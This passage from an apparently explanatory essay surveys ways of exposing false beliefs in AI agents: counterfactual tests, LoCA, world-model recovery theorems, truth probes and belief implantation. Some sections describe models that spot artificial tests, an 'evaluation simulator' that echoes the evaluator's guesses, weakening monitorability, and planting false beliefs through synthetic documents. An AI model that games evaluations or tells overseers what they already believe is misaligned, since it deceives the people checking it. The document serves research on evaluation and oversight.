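| Chance that A closes | Decisions needed to justify 9 tests | Decisions needed to justify 100 tests |
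|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 | 200 |
| 10% | 90 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 900 | 10,000 |

These figures assume that the robot would otherwise stay on C permanently. If the manager will notice when A closes and can make the robot explore then, it is better to wait until then to test B. After the closure, each trip along B earns 3 more than a trip along C, so testing B no longer reduces the robot's reward. The objection is therefore convincing for systems that can explore safely after a change, but much weaker for systems that have stopped learning or whose first mistake could do serious damage.

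Some errors aren't worth any effort to correct. Value equivalence permits a false belief about the scenery on B, and that belief would do no harm even if A closed.

The calculation also assumes the closure happens by chance, which is unsafe when someone gains from the system's mistakes. Ring positions were rare in ordinary Go, so an estimate based on past games would have given them very little weight, but the adversary created them in game after game. If an agent is honest only because it overestimates the risk of detection, correcting that error could cause the harm, so developers would need to improve detection or change the payoffs first.

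## Can tests that change the situation expose the belief?

A *counterfactual test* puts a system in a situation that its normal choices would not produce. An accurate robot and a mistaken one can behave differently there, so the earlier proof about outcome scores does not rule out detecting the false belief.

### Forcing, removing and paying

The simplest test is to overrule the delivery robot and send it along route B. The trip earns 7 but the robot's table predicts 2, so one trip exposes the error if the operator can read the prediction. Without the prediction, the trip shows only what B is worth.

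The operator can instead close A, which doesn't require reading the table. The mistaken robot then takes C, so the operator learns that it ranks C above B, but not by how much, since estimates of 6 and 5.9 would lead to the same choice as 6 and 2. Closing each route the robot chooses, one after another, reveals its full ranking. With ten routes, this takes eight closures.

The operator can measure the value the robot gives B, not just its rank, by leaving all the routes open and offering a growing bonus for taking B. The mistaken robot values B at 2 plus the bonus, so it switches from A once the bonus passes 8, while an accurate robot switches once it passes 3. The operator knows from the log that the robot has learned A's value of 10, and can calculate that the robot values B at 10 − 8 = 2. This assumes that the robot counts the bonus at face value and always takes the route it values most.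 If it chooses partly at random, the operator can look for the bonus at which it takes A and B equally often.

The bonus test also depends on the operator knowing the robot's goal. The table includes the earlier robot that judges B correctly but avoids hills, and its goal here subtracts 5 for hills.

| Test | Accurate robot | Mistaken robot | Accurate robot that avoids hills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced trip along B | Predicts 7, earns 7 | Predicts 2, earns 7 | Predicts 7, earns 7 |
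| A closed | Takes B | Takes C | Takes C |
| Growing bonus for B | Switches at 3 | Switches at 8 | Switches at 8 |

The closure and the bonus can't distinguish the mistaken robot from the one that avoids hills, but the forced trip can if the operator can read the robot's predictions. Choices between carefully designed pairs of goals can also distinguish them, as explained below.

### Branching from the middle of a run

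Some agents produce readable predictions about the plans they reject. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and generates pictures of the states it expects. The published traces include its rejected alternatives and its comments on them, but they show real results only for the plan it carried out. Sokoban involves no chance, so a tester could run each rejected plan in a copy of the puzzle and compare the pictures with what happens.

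If an agent has already taken many steps, the tester needs to return to the moment of decision. Resuming from a state saved at that point takes much less compute than starting over. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) gives the compute for K separate runs as K × (P + F), where P is the compute needed to reach the decision and F is the compute needed to finish from there. Branching from one saved state takes P + K × F. If an agent takes 30 steps to reach a decision and 10 to finish, four separate runs take 160 steps and four branches take 70.

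*Procedural Exposure Bias in Skill-Augmented Language Model Agents* (2026) forces a language agent to take a reference action in one copy of the environment and a competing action in another, then lets the agent continue by itself in each. One measure is how many extra steps the agent needs after the competing action. This measure covers only pairs in which the agent succeeds in both copies, so it leaves out cases where the competing action ruined the task.

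A tester can also change the situation and leave the choice to the agent. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) saves the agent's context, the environment and the conversation at points where the agent might behave differently. It then restores each saved state and has a simulated user respond differently. Like closing route A, this shows what the agent does in situations it would rarely reach, but not what it expected from the actions it rejected.

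Even with saved states, testing every decision can take a lot of computation. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) studies agents that search for documents and may make a dozen decisions before answering. A correct answer doesn't show which of those decisions were essential and which were misleading. The method predicts how much each action contributed, replays randomly selected decisions with a different action, and uses the results to correct the predictions. It chooses the alternative action using only what came before the decision, so later events can't influence the comparison.

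Branching has already exposed errors of this kind. In a 2026 study by Gao and colleagues, it showed that a critic ranked an agent's possible actions only slightly better than chance. But each branch measures how good an action is only for the agent that continues from it.

### Changing a payoff after learning

Psychologists use a related test, *outcome devaluation*, to check whether an animal's choices depend on what it knows about the results of those choices. They train the animal to work for a food, make that food less attractive, and see whether the animal works less. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits Adams with the classic finding that moderately trained animals work less after this change but heavily trained ones don't.

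In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. In the last stage of training, one group practiced for two days and the other for seven. Before each test, the mice could drink as much as they wanted of one flavor for 45 minutes. They could then press the lever for 10 minutes, but it produced no drink. This prevented them from learning the drink's new value during the test, so any adjustment had to come from what they already knew.

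The briefly trained mice pressed less after filling up on the flavor they had worked for than after filling up on the other. The heavily trained mice pressed about equally in both cases. In another test, the drink arrived every 20 seconds unless a mouse pressed the lever, which restarted the wait. The heavily trained mice pressed more and received fewer drinks.

When Manusky and colleagues suppressed activity in a brain region involved in habits, heavily trained mice adjusted to the devalued flavor again. The mice had apparently kept their knowledge of what the lever did but hadn't been using it. Failing a devaluation test therefore doesn't show that a system has a false belief.

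The effect of training also varies between experiments. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats adjusted after 16 training sessions but not after two or eight. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that pressed a lever for alcohol still adjusted after at least 100 sessions.

### Local changes in reinforcement learning

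van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, adapted this idea for reinforcement learning. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation. The test has three stages:

1. The agent learns a task with two end points. Reaching the first, T1, pays 4 and reaching the second, T2, pays 2.
2. The payment at T1 drops to 1. The agent trains only in a small zone around T1 that it can't leave, so it sees the new payment but doesn't revisit anywhere else.
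3. The researchers start the agent about midway between the end points and see which one it reaches, while it continues to train on the whole task.

An agent that knows how its environment fits together should head for T2 immediately. The researchers count how much further training it needs, weighting each training step by the share of test runs that fail to reach T2. In a small grid world, the results were:

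| Method | Training steps lost |
|---|---|
| Learned world model with thorough planning | 0 |
| Learned world model, updating only the current state's value | 1,720 |
| Sarsa, which learns no world model | 14,920 |
| Q-learning, which learns no world model | 39,520 |

Having a world model wasn't enough. In a separate comparison, a model that predicted one step ahead lost 1,680 steps, while one that predicted five steps ahead lost 34,770. A five-step prediction depends on what the agent does in between, so this model had learned where the agent's old policy led. Its prediction was correct while the agent was heading for T1 but misleading once the agent needed to turn around.

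van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero on a task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill. At its best setting it lost 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa. It adapted better than a method without a world model, but not immediately.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test so that an agent either adapts or doesn't. In a grid world, they compared three agents that used world models and had performed about equally well on the original task. Only one adapted to the change. The other two mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing, while Sarsa kept going to T1 and collected the reward of 1.

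They then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn world models from images, on a jointed arm that could reach for either of two targets. Neither adapted when the reward at one target, T1, changed. DreamerV2 failed whether or not it kept its old experience, but its predicted rewards showed different false beliefs. If it kept the experience, it continued to overestimate T1 because its memory still contained many visits with a reward of 4. If the researchers cleared the memory when the reward changed, it predicted T1 correctly but forgot the rewards everywhere else.

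*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) presents a remedy that deletes old experience only from states near those in newly arriving experience. This removes outdated records of the reward at T1 while keeping the agent's knowledge of other places. The method substantially improved adaptation in both PlaNet and DreamerV2.

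Passing the test is still weak evidence of accurate beliefs. If we ignore discounting, an agent that knows the reward at T1 will pass with any estimate for T2 between 1 and 4. It could believe that the reward at T2 is 3.9, almost twice the true value. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) also notes that LoCA tests only a narrow kind of reward change.

Broader changes are more realistic but harder to interpret. In *Mars* (2024), DreamerV3 trained on the survival game Crafter earned an average reward of 11.5 in the original game and between 1.2 and 6.4 in seven versions with altered rules. Some of those versions may be harder for any player, so the drop doesn't measure how much reward the agent lost because of false beliefs. Wan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each agent with the best policy for the changed task.

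### Searching for the worst case

A tester can search for the change that makes the system lose the most, instead of choosing one change in advance. Suppose route A is closed and the operator offers a bonus for B. The mistaken robot values C at 6 and B at 2 plus the bonus, so it takes C until the bonus reaches 4. When the bonus is just under 4, the robot earns 4 from C but could have earned almost 11 from B. It loses almost 7, the sum of its errors about B (5) and C (2). If A is closed and there is no bonus, the robot loses only 3.

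Random testing could easily miss this. If the tester picked bonuses at random between 0 and 100, only one in 25 would be below 4, and the robot would correctly choose B in all the other tests. A search that starts with no bonus and raises it for as long as the loss grows would reach the worst case within a few steps. The attack on KataGo used a much more powerful search of this kind to find positions that years of ordinary play had not exposed.

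The search needs a way to measure loss. In a game, the adversary can use its own wins, but for the robot, somebody has to know what reward B would have produced. A large loss doesn't prove a false belief, since the system may have planned badly with accurate beliefs. And if a search finds nothing, it may have been too weak.

### Recovering a world model from choices

The bonus test recovers a single estimate. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that choices can reveal a whole world model if the agent is competent at enough goals. The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities for what each action leads to. It also assumes that the agent sees the current state and doesn't choose at random.

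The tester gives the agent goals made up of steps to complete in order, sometimes with a choice between two or more sequences. A goal's *depth*, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent has a *failure rate* of δ (delta) if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any policy could achieve.

Let p be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Theorem 1 gives a way to estimate p from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

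√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method can be applied to the robot's belief about how often it would arrive on time along B:

1. The tester offers the robot two goals. For the first, it must flash a green light and then make 50 trips along B, with at most k of them on time. For the second, it must flash a red light and make 50 trips along B, with more than k on time.
2. The tester starts with k = 0. Almost any robot flashes red, because at least one punctual trip in 50 is very likely.
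3. The tester raises k until the robot flashes green.
4. The value of k at the switch is the median number of punctual trips the robot expects. Dividing it by 50 gives the estimated probability.

A robot that correctly believes it would be on time 60 percent of the time switches at k = 30, while one that believes it would be on time 20 percent of the time switches at k = 10. The tester only needs to see the color of the light, so the robot never has to make the trips. The tester can find the switch in at most six questions by halving the range of possible values each time.

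This test also distinguishes a false belief from an aversion to hills. Both goals require the same 50 trips along B, so an aversion to hills would give the robot no reason to prefer either goal. Its choice therefore depends only on how punctual it expects to be, provided that it pursues the goals it is given.

The error bound follows from how early or late the agent can switch. Let N be the number of trips. Each trip adds two steps to the goal and the light adds one, so n = 2N + 1. At the switching point, the chance of at least k punctual trips must be no less than (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), and so must the chance of at most k. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of a result at least t standard deviations above the average is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same holds below the average. Together, these conditions require

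t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

The standard deviation of the number of punctual trips is √(Np(1 − p)). Multiplying it by the largest possible t and dividing by N gives the bound in the theorem.

For p = 0.6 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.073 with 50 trips and at most 0.023 with 500. The bound is much less useful for rare events. If p is 0.001, the bound with 50 trips is 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be competent at all these goals and still have a very poor estimate of how likely a rare accident is.

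### How well the recovery works

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps, and each agent then planned with the world model it had learned. The tester saw only the agents' choices. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 5,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
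|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

Longer goals roughly halved the error for the best-trained agents but hardly changed it for the least-trained ones, which were trained on 500 steps. The error measures how much the recovered model differs from the real environment. The least-trained agents had inaccurate beliefs, so recovering those beliefs more precisely did little to reduce the error.

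Every agent failed completely at some goals, so Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered models were still fairly accurate when the agents did well on average, which suggests the method can work despite some incompetence, at least in small environments.

Theorem 2 shows that if an agent is competent only at goals it must achieve with its very next action, its choices put no limits on the probabilities. The proof considers an environment in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal, whether the chance of reaching the desired state is 1 percent or 99 percent.

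This doesn't contradict the bonus test, which also concerns an immediate result. The goals in Theorem 2 only let the agent pick the action most likely to succeed. A bonus gives the tester a scale for measuring the difference between two options, as the number of successes, k, does in Theorem 1.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends Theorem 1 to agents that choose partly at random or can't observe everything. For agents that randomize, the extension requires a failure rate below one half. Without this limit, the robot could qualify by flipping a coin to pick its light. Exactly one of the two results must occur, so if the robot then does its best, it succeeds half the time whatever the value of k. Its failure rate is never above one half, but its choices contain no information about B.

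### Agents that adapt to many changes

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a related theorem about changes in the environment instead of the goal. The theorem applies to an agent that is told how its environment has changed and must choose well without further training. If the agent chooses optimally after a large enough set of changes, a tester can recover the causal model of everything that affects its reward. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the tester recovers an approximate model.

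The method gradually mixes one change with another and looks for the point where the agent's choice switches. For example, the operator could tell the robot that A has probability q of being blocked, which would make it worth 0. The expected reward for A is then 10 × (1 − q). A robot with accurate estimates switches to B when q passes 0.3, while the mistaken robot switches to C when q passes 0.4. The mistaken robot's switch shows that it estimates C at 6. To find its estimate for B, the operator would have to make C less attractive too.

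The theorem covers almost all decision problems in which the agent's choice affects its reward but not the environment. It applies only if the agent chooses well after changes to any of the relevant variables, including combinations of changes. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that can handle fewer changes to reveal only part of the causal model.

### What competence does and doesn't imply

Theorem 1 and the theorem on changing environments rule out large false beliefs by assuming broad competence. Suppose the robot believes it would be on time on 20 percent of trips along B, when the true figure is 60 percent. For k = 20, it would choose the goal of at most 20 punctual trips, which has about a 0.3 percent chance of success, even though the other goal is almost certain to succeed. The robot is therefore not competent at these goals, so Theorem 1 can't be used to rule out its false belief.

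A robot tested on one goal can be perfectly competent and hold almost any belief about things that don't affect that goal, as the delivery robot can while all three routes are open. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) similarly concludes that, even for a competent, optimal agent, we can at best infer from past behavior a range of possible beliefs and of choices it might make in new environments.

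To find false beliefs, a tester needs to assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own world model, rather than that it does well in the real environment. Richens and colleagues describe this alternative near the end of their paper. Under this assumption, the same procedure recovers the agent's world model, whether it is true or false. For the mistaken robot, it gives a probability of about 0.2, which the tester can compare with the true 0.6.

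This assumption can fail too. The overtrained mice didn't act on what they knew, and the Manhattan route planners seemed to have no single map. For systems like these, the procedure may return numbers that don't correspond to any stable belief.

### Too many situations to test

The number of tests grows quickly with the size of the environment. The experiment with 20 states and five actions involved 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities. At six questions per probability, a full test would take 12,000. With 1,000 states, there would be 5 million probabilities and 30 million questions. Known regularities can reduce these figures. For example, if only a few next states are possible after each action, the tester can skip the rest.

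Closing roads has a similar problem. If a false belief matters only when three particular roads out of 30 are closed, there are 4,060 sets of three to try. False beliefs about roads two steps off the path are especially easy to miss. In the earlier example, B forks into a bridge and a tunnel. Closing A and C sends the robot along B, but it may still avoid the tunnel until the operator closes the bridge as well.

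### Dangerous actions and unreliable simulators

Forcing an action is unacceptable if it could kill someone, and a tester can't restore the real world from a saved state. The bonus and light tests are safer, because a copy of the robot can make the first choice without anyone carrying it out. But these tests reveal only what the robot believes, so the tester still needs ground truth about the dangerous action to call the belief false.

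A simulator can expose the robot's false belief about B only if it simulates B accurately. Suppose an engineer builds one from the robot's delivery log, which contains no trips along B, and fills the gap with the robot's estimate of 2. Every simulated trip along B will then confirm the false belief.

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) reports a similar failure in DreamerV2, which improves its policy only by practicing inside its own world model. After lava became harmless, the model kept predicting that it was harmful. A longer route around the lava still worked, so the agent kept taking it and collected no evidence against the prediction. The agent ran hundreds of practice updates for each update to the model, but they all used the same false belief.

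### Systems that learn from the test or recognize it

A test can also change the belief it is supposed to measure. If the robot is still learning, one forced trip along B corrects its estimate from 2 to 7, and an operator who hasn't recorded the earlier estimate can no longer find out what it was. The bonus test has the same problem, because the robot's first trip along B corrects the estimate. The operator can raise the bonus slowly and record the amount at which the robot first switches to B, but can't try bonuses in any order. Wan and colleagues avoid this problem by stopping all learning during evaluation. For a language agent, a tester can restore the saved state before each new question.

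A system that understands the test may also change its behavior. If the robot with accurate estimates knew that the bonus for B would keep growing, it could refuse at 3 and wait for more. If it then switched at 8, it would look like the mistaken robot. The operator can prevent this by making each offer to a separate copy of the robot and truthfully telling each copy that it will get no other offers.

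Language models may also detect that a situation is artificial. A request to flash a light and make exactly 50 trips doesn't look like ordinary work, and a model might give the answer the tester seems to want. A test that branches from a real conversation should be harder to recognize, because everything before the branch actually happened. A forced action is more suspicious, since it adds a step to the agent's history that the agent might never have taken. In *Procedural Exposure Bias in Skill-Augmented Language Model Agents*, both branches begin with an imposed action, so a reaction to being overruled should affect both, though it could affect them unequally if one action seems stranger to the agent.

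## Can asking the model or reading its internal states expose the belief?

Suppose the delivery robot can talk. An operator could ask it how much a trip along route B would earn, which is far easier than closing a road. But the amount the robot states can differ from the estimate it represents internally and uses to choose a route, and from the true amount.

| Robot states | Robot represents | True value | Interpretation |
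|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 | Honest report of a false belief |
| 7 | 2 | 7 | Right answer despite a false belief |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | Wrong answer despite an accurate belief |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | Honest report of an accurate belief |

An operator who compares answers with the truth would correctly flag the first robot, miss the second and wrongly flag the third. The second case is realistic for a language model, which might repeat a figure from its training data when asked but not use it to plan a route.

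### Do stated probabilities match decisions?

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, tested whether the probabilities that language models state could be the beliefs behind their decisions. They gave each model evidence about a patient and asked, in separate conversations, for the probability of a condition and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. Two tasks used real data on heart disease and diabetes, and two used an expert's statistical models of fever and crying in children. The language models were GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each task had 200 cases, repeated five times.

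In the main test, the researchers checked whether the true diagnosis helps predict the model's decision once its stated probability is known. Suppose a model states a 30 percent probability of illness for each of 200 patients, 60 of whom are ill. It diagnoses illness in 30 of the 60 ill patients but in only 14 of the 140 healthy ones. The model never sees the true diagnoses, so it must be using evidence that its stated 30 percent leaves out. A rational agent that really believed 30 percent for all 200 patients would diagnose both groups at the same rate.

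The test works regardless of how heavily the model weights different mistakes. It also works if the model is risk-averse or its decisions vary randomly, provided that the variation is unrelated to the patient.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed. To measure how badly they failed, the researchers predicted each decision with and without the true diagnosis. Adding the diagnosis reduced the prediction error by 0 to 23 percent.

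Some of this could have an innocent explanation, such as a model being more cautious with older patients, who might also be ill more often. When the researchers included the patient's evidence in the predictions, adding the true diagnosis still significantly improved them in 12 of the 16 combinations, but in 9 of the 16 the improvement was under 3 percent. The stated probabilities therefore often contained most, but rarely all, of the information behind the decisions.

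The models did better on a second test, which checked that a higher stated probability never made a model less likely to diagnose the condition rather than rule it out. Between those two choices, only Llama 4 Scout on the diabetes task had significant violations, in half of the comparisons. Choices that involved deferring produced more violations, although GPT-5 with high reasoning had none.

A stable belief also shouldn't depend on the rule used to score it. When Yamin and colleagues told the models which scoring rule would apply, the answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed about as much as when the researchers repeated the question. Llama 4 Scout's answers typically changed by 22 percentage points, compared with about 10 on repetition.

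Passing these tests doesn't prove that a stated probability is a belief, because an agent that states random numbers and makes random decisions would pass the main test.

The delivery robot would also pass this test, whatever it said about B. Because it always takes A, its choices can't reveal any information that it left out of its answer. The operator has to make the belief relevant to the robot's choice, for example by closing A or offering a bonus for B, before comparing its answers with its choices. If they match across many such changes, the operator has some reason to trust the robot's answers about options that are harder to test. Smolin and Wilder's experiments suggest that such trust is more reasonable for highly capable language models, whose answers to different requests fit a single degree of belief fairly well.

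### Why feedback can't guarantee honest answers

Developers could try to train a model to report honestly what it believes, including about things they can't observe. The problem of getting an AI system to do this is called *eliciting latent knowledge*. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behavior is certain to solve it.

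They call an answer *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it gives the value the system considers most likely. A soccer referee who trusts a mistaken linesman makes an honest call that isn't truthful. To find a false belief, an operator needs honest answers. An honest robot would say B earns 2. Rewarding it for giving the true value, 7, could correct the belief but wouldn't reveal it, and the operator would already have to know that value.

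Developers therefore have to train on questions they can check and hope that honesty carries over to the rest. Suppose they know the rewards for 100 other routes, about which the robot also has accurate beliefs. Nobody has driven B, and the developers guess that it earns 9. Training on the 100 routes can't distinguish between three kinds of system:

| System | Answers about the 100 routes | Answer about B |
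|---|---|---|
| Always truthful | Correct | 7 |
| Honest, with a false belief about B | Correct | 2 |
| Says what the evaluator believes | Correct | 9 |

Friedl and colleagues call the last kind an *evaluation simulator*. The developers would hear their own guess repeated and conclude that the robot agreed.

The theorem has four assumptions:

1. The system earns a reward when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
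2. The evaluator is always right in the training situations.
3. The evaluator is wrong in at least one situation outside training.
4. The training strategy is indifferent between systems that perform optimally in training, so it may produce any of them.

The proof compares two goals:

1. One goal is to give the answer most likely to be true. The other is to give the answer that the evaluator believes.
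2. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training, so both goals favor the same answers there.
3. A system that always pursues the second goal is therefore optimal in training, and the training strategy may produce it.
4. In a situation where the evaluator is wrong, that system gives the evaluator's wrong answer instead of its own best guess.

This risk remains even when feedback during training is perfect, and errors in the feedback make it worse. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, a system that copies them earns the highest reward. A companion theorem shows that when the evaluator makes such mistakes, every optimal system is an evaluation simulator in almost all environments of a certain kind.

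The main theorem shows only that training may produce a simulator, not how likely that is. Actual training methods favor some solutions over others, and they might favor honesty. The theorem also assumes that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, so it doesn't cover cases where a question means different things to each.

The paper also shows that honest and truthful answers coincide for a system that has enough information and chooses almost optimally after any change to its environment. This result relies on Richens and Everitt's theorem and, like that theorem, rules out false beliefs by assuming broad competence, so it doesn't help to find them.

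### What written reasoning shows about rejected options

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the robot wrote "B would earn only 2, so A is better", the operator could read the false belief without asking. But a model can choose A without mentioning B, and that omission isn't evidence that its belief about B is accurate. A written reason may also be invented, since the reasons models write often differ from those that best explain their choices.

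This source of evidence may also be getting weaker. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests advanced models before their release. In December 2026, it announced in the post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

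Taylor and colleagues define an agent as monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. An inert false belief doesn't change the agent's actions, so a monitor could notice the error only if the agent mentioned the belief in writing.

### Reading a value directly

An engineer can sometimes read a system's estimates directly instead of asking about them. The delivery robot keeps its estimates in a table, AlphaZero's value output scores any position, and a reward model scores any answer. The engineer can read these numbers for rejected options as easily as for chosen ones.

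To check a network's estimate for a position, an engineer needs only the position's true value, which a computer can calculate in a game as small as tic-tac-toe. In a larger game, the engineer might compare the estimate with the result of a long search and investigate large differences. But the search relies on the same network and can share its errors, as the Go program KataGo's search did in positions with ring-shaped groups of stones.

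Reading a number from a system's internal states also doesn't show that the system uses it to choose actions. In PPO training, for example, the critic estimates value but normally plays no part in choosing actions.

### How a truth probe works

A language model has no table of beliefs to read. Instead, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads information from the model's *activations*, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. A truth probe takes four steps:

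1. Collect statements with known answers, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan".
2. Run the model on each statement and record the activations at one layer of the network.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the true statements from the false ones.
4. Apply the classifier to a new statement, such as "Pulmonary fibrosis can cause clubbing".

The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. If the total is positive, it labels the statement true. One simple way to choose the weights is to subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones.

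Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average 3 and 1 for true statements and 1 and 1 for false ones. The weights are then 2 and 0. A constant of −4 puts the boundary halfway between the groups. A new statement with activations of 2.5 and 6 gets

2 × 2.5 + 0 × 6 − 4 = 1,

so the probe labels it true. It ignores the second activation, which was the same on average for both groups.

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, built a probe like this for Claude 3.5 Haiku from 200 pairs of correct and incorrect translations between English and Spanish. The probe was also about 95 percent accurate on statements about cities and about which of two numbers is larger, so it had learned more than how to recognize a bad translation.

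### Objections to truth probes

An influential early method did without labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer. They trained a probe to assign the statements probabilities p and q that minimize

(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. The best possible probe therefore gives one statement a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0. Because its training doesn't use answers supplied by people, such a probe could in principle reveal what a model believes about questions that people get wrong.

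Farquhar and colleagues showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that many things other than truth meet these conditions. For example, a probe could give p = 1 and q = 0 whenever a question mentions a bridge, and p = 0 and q = 1 otherwise. Both terms would always be zero, so the probe would get a perfect score even though it only detects bridges. In their experiments, the method could detect an irrelevant word or a character's opinion instead of the right answer.

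Labels reduce this problem but don't remove it. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann found that existing probes often failed on simple variations, such as negated statements. They also pointed out that a probe might learn a property that usually accompanies truth, such as being widely believed. If a probe labels a popular misconception true, the model may believe it, or the probe may be detecting its popularity.

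Yamin and colleagues add that labels bring outside information into the probe, which makes its output harder to interpret as the model's own belief. If an engineer trains a probe on the statement "B earns 7" with the label "true", the probe may learn to classify that statement as true regardless of what the model represents. It is safer to train the probe only on unrelated facts that the model clearly represents correctly.

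There is better evidence that models use some of the directions probes find. Marks and Tegmark compared several kinds of probe in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). According to *What happens when you train models on false facts*, the simple method based on differences between averages generalized at least as well as logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a classifier. Shifting the activations in the direction the probe found also changed the model's judgments about whether statements were true.

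### Knowledge that a model doesn't state

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model holds a false belief. *Inside-Out* (2025) consistently found that language models encode more factual knowledge than they express. In an extreme case, a model had perfect knowledge of an answer by the study's internal measure but was very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated attempts.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the right answer in any one reply. A sample of 1,000 replies has about a 1 percent chance of including it. An evaluator who read all 1,000 would probably conclude that the model was ignorant or mistaken. Yes-or-no questions partly avoid this problem because the model only has to judge an answer, not produce it.

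MedGemma's claim that pulmonary fibrosis doesn't usually cause clubbing could be a case of this kind. If a reliable probe labeled "Pulmonary fibrosis can cause clubbing" true, that would suggest the model had the right information but didn't use it in its explanation. If it labeled the statement false, that would support the idea that the model has a false belief. Either way, the evaluator would need a medical source to know which answer is correct.

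### What editing a belief can show

Researchers often test a probe by editing the activations it reads and checking whether the model's behavior changes. This test can mislead when a belief is inert.

Suppose an engineer thinks that a certain number inside the robot is its estimate for B, and changes it from 2 to 7. The robot still takes A, which it values at 10. It would also take A if the engineer had misread the number and changed something the robot never uses. The unchanged choice therefore can't show whether the engineer found the belief. Closing A makes the difference visible:

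| Edit | Choice with A open | Choice with A closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | C |
| Estimate for B changed from 2 to 7 | A | B |
| Unused number changed from 2 to 7 | A | C |

The engineer could instead leave A open and raise the estimate for B to 11, which would make the robot take B. But in a neural network, an edit that large can push the activations far outside their normal range and disrupt other calculations. A smaller edit combined with a changed situation is easier to interpret.

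Even a successful edit doesn't fully establish what the number represents. If the engineer removed the hill penalty from the robot that judges B correctly but avoids hills, that robot would also choose B instead of C when A closed. To tell whether the number represents a false belief about B or a penalty for hills, the engineer could check whether the edit changes the reward the robot predicts for B or only its preference for driving there.

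The edit also can't show whether the original belief was false. Changing the estimate from 2 to 7 has the same effect on the robot's choices whether B really earns 7 or 2. The engineer still needs a trip along B, or some other source of ground truth.

### Planting a false belief and looking for it

Evaluators usually don't know in advance which false beliefs a model has, so they can't easily tell whether a detection method works. Planting a known false belief avoids this problem.

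Wang and colleagues used *synthetic document finetuning* to implant false beliefs in a language model. They began with a detailed description of a world in which a false claim was true, such as one where people bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model planned, wrote and revised about 40,000 documents consistent with that world. They then trained the target model on the documents as if they were ordinary text.

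The tests used multiple-choice and open-ended questions. In the strictest test, the model read descriptions of both the false world and the real one and judged which was more likely. The method planted all but the most implausible claims. Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used that law to solve a physics problem but rejected it when it saw both descriptions.

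A model's answer to a single question can therefore be misleading about what it believes. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which replicated some of these results, argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than beliefs that are easy to check, and describes measurement as the central problem in this kind of research.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed a more thorough set of tests. They planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and compared three methods of planting them: stating the claim in the model's instructions, editing selected parts of the network, and synthetic document finetuning.

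The first tests checked whether the models used a claim without being asked about it. For the cake claim, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Models with the claim in their instructions and models trained on documents both tended to use it. Editing selected parts of the network mostly failed to produce a coherent belief.

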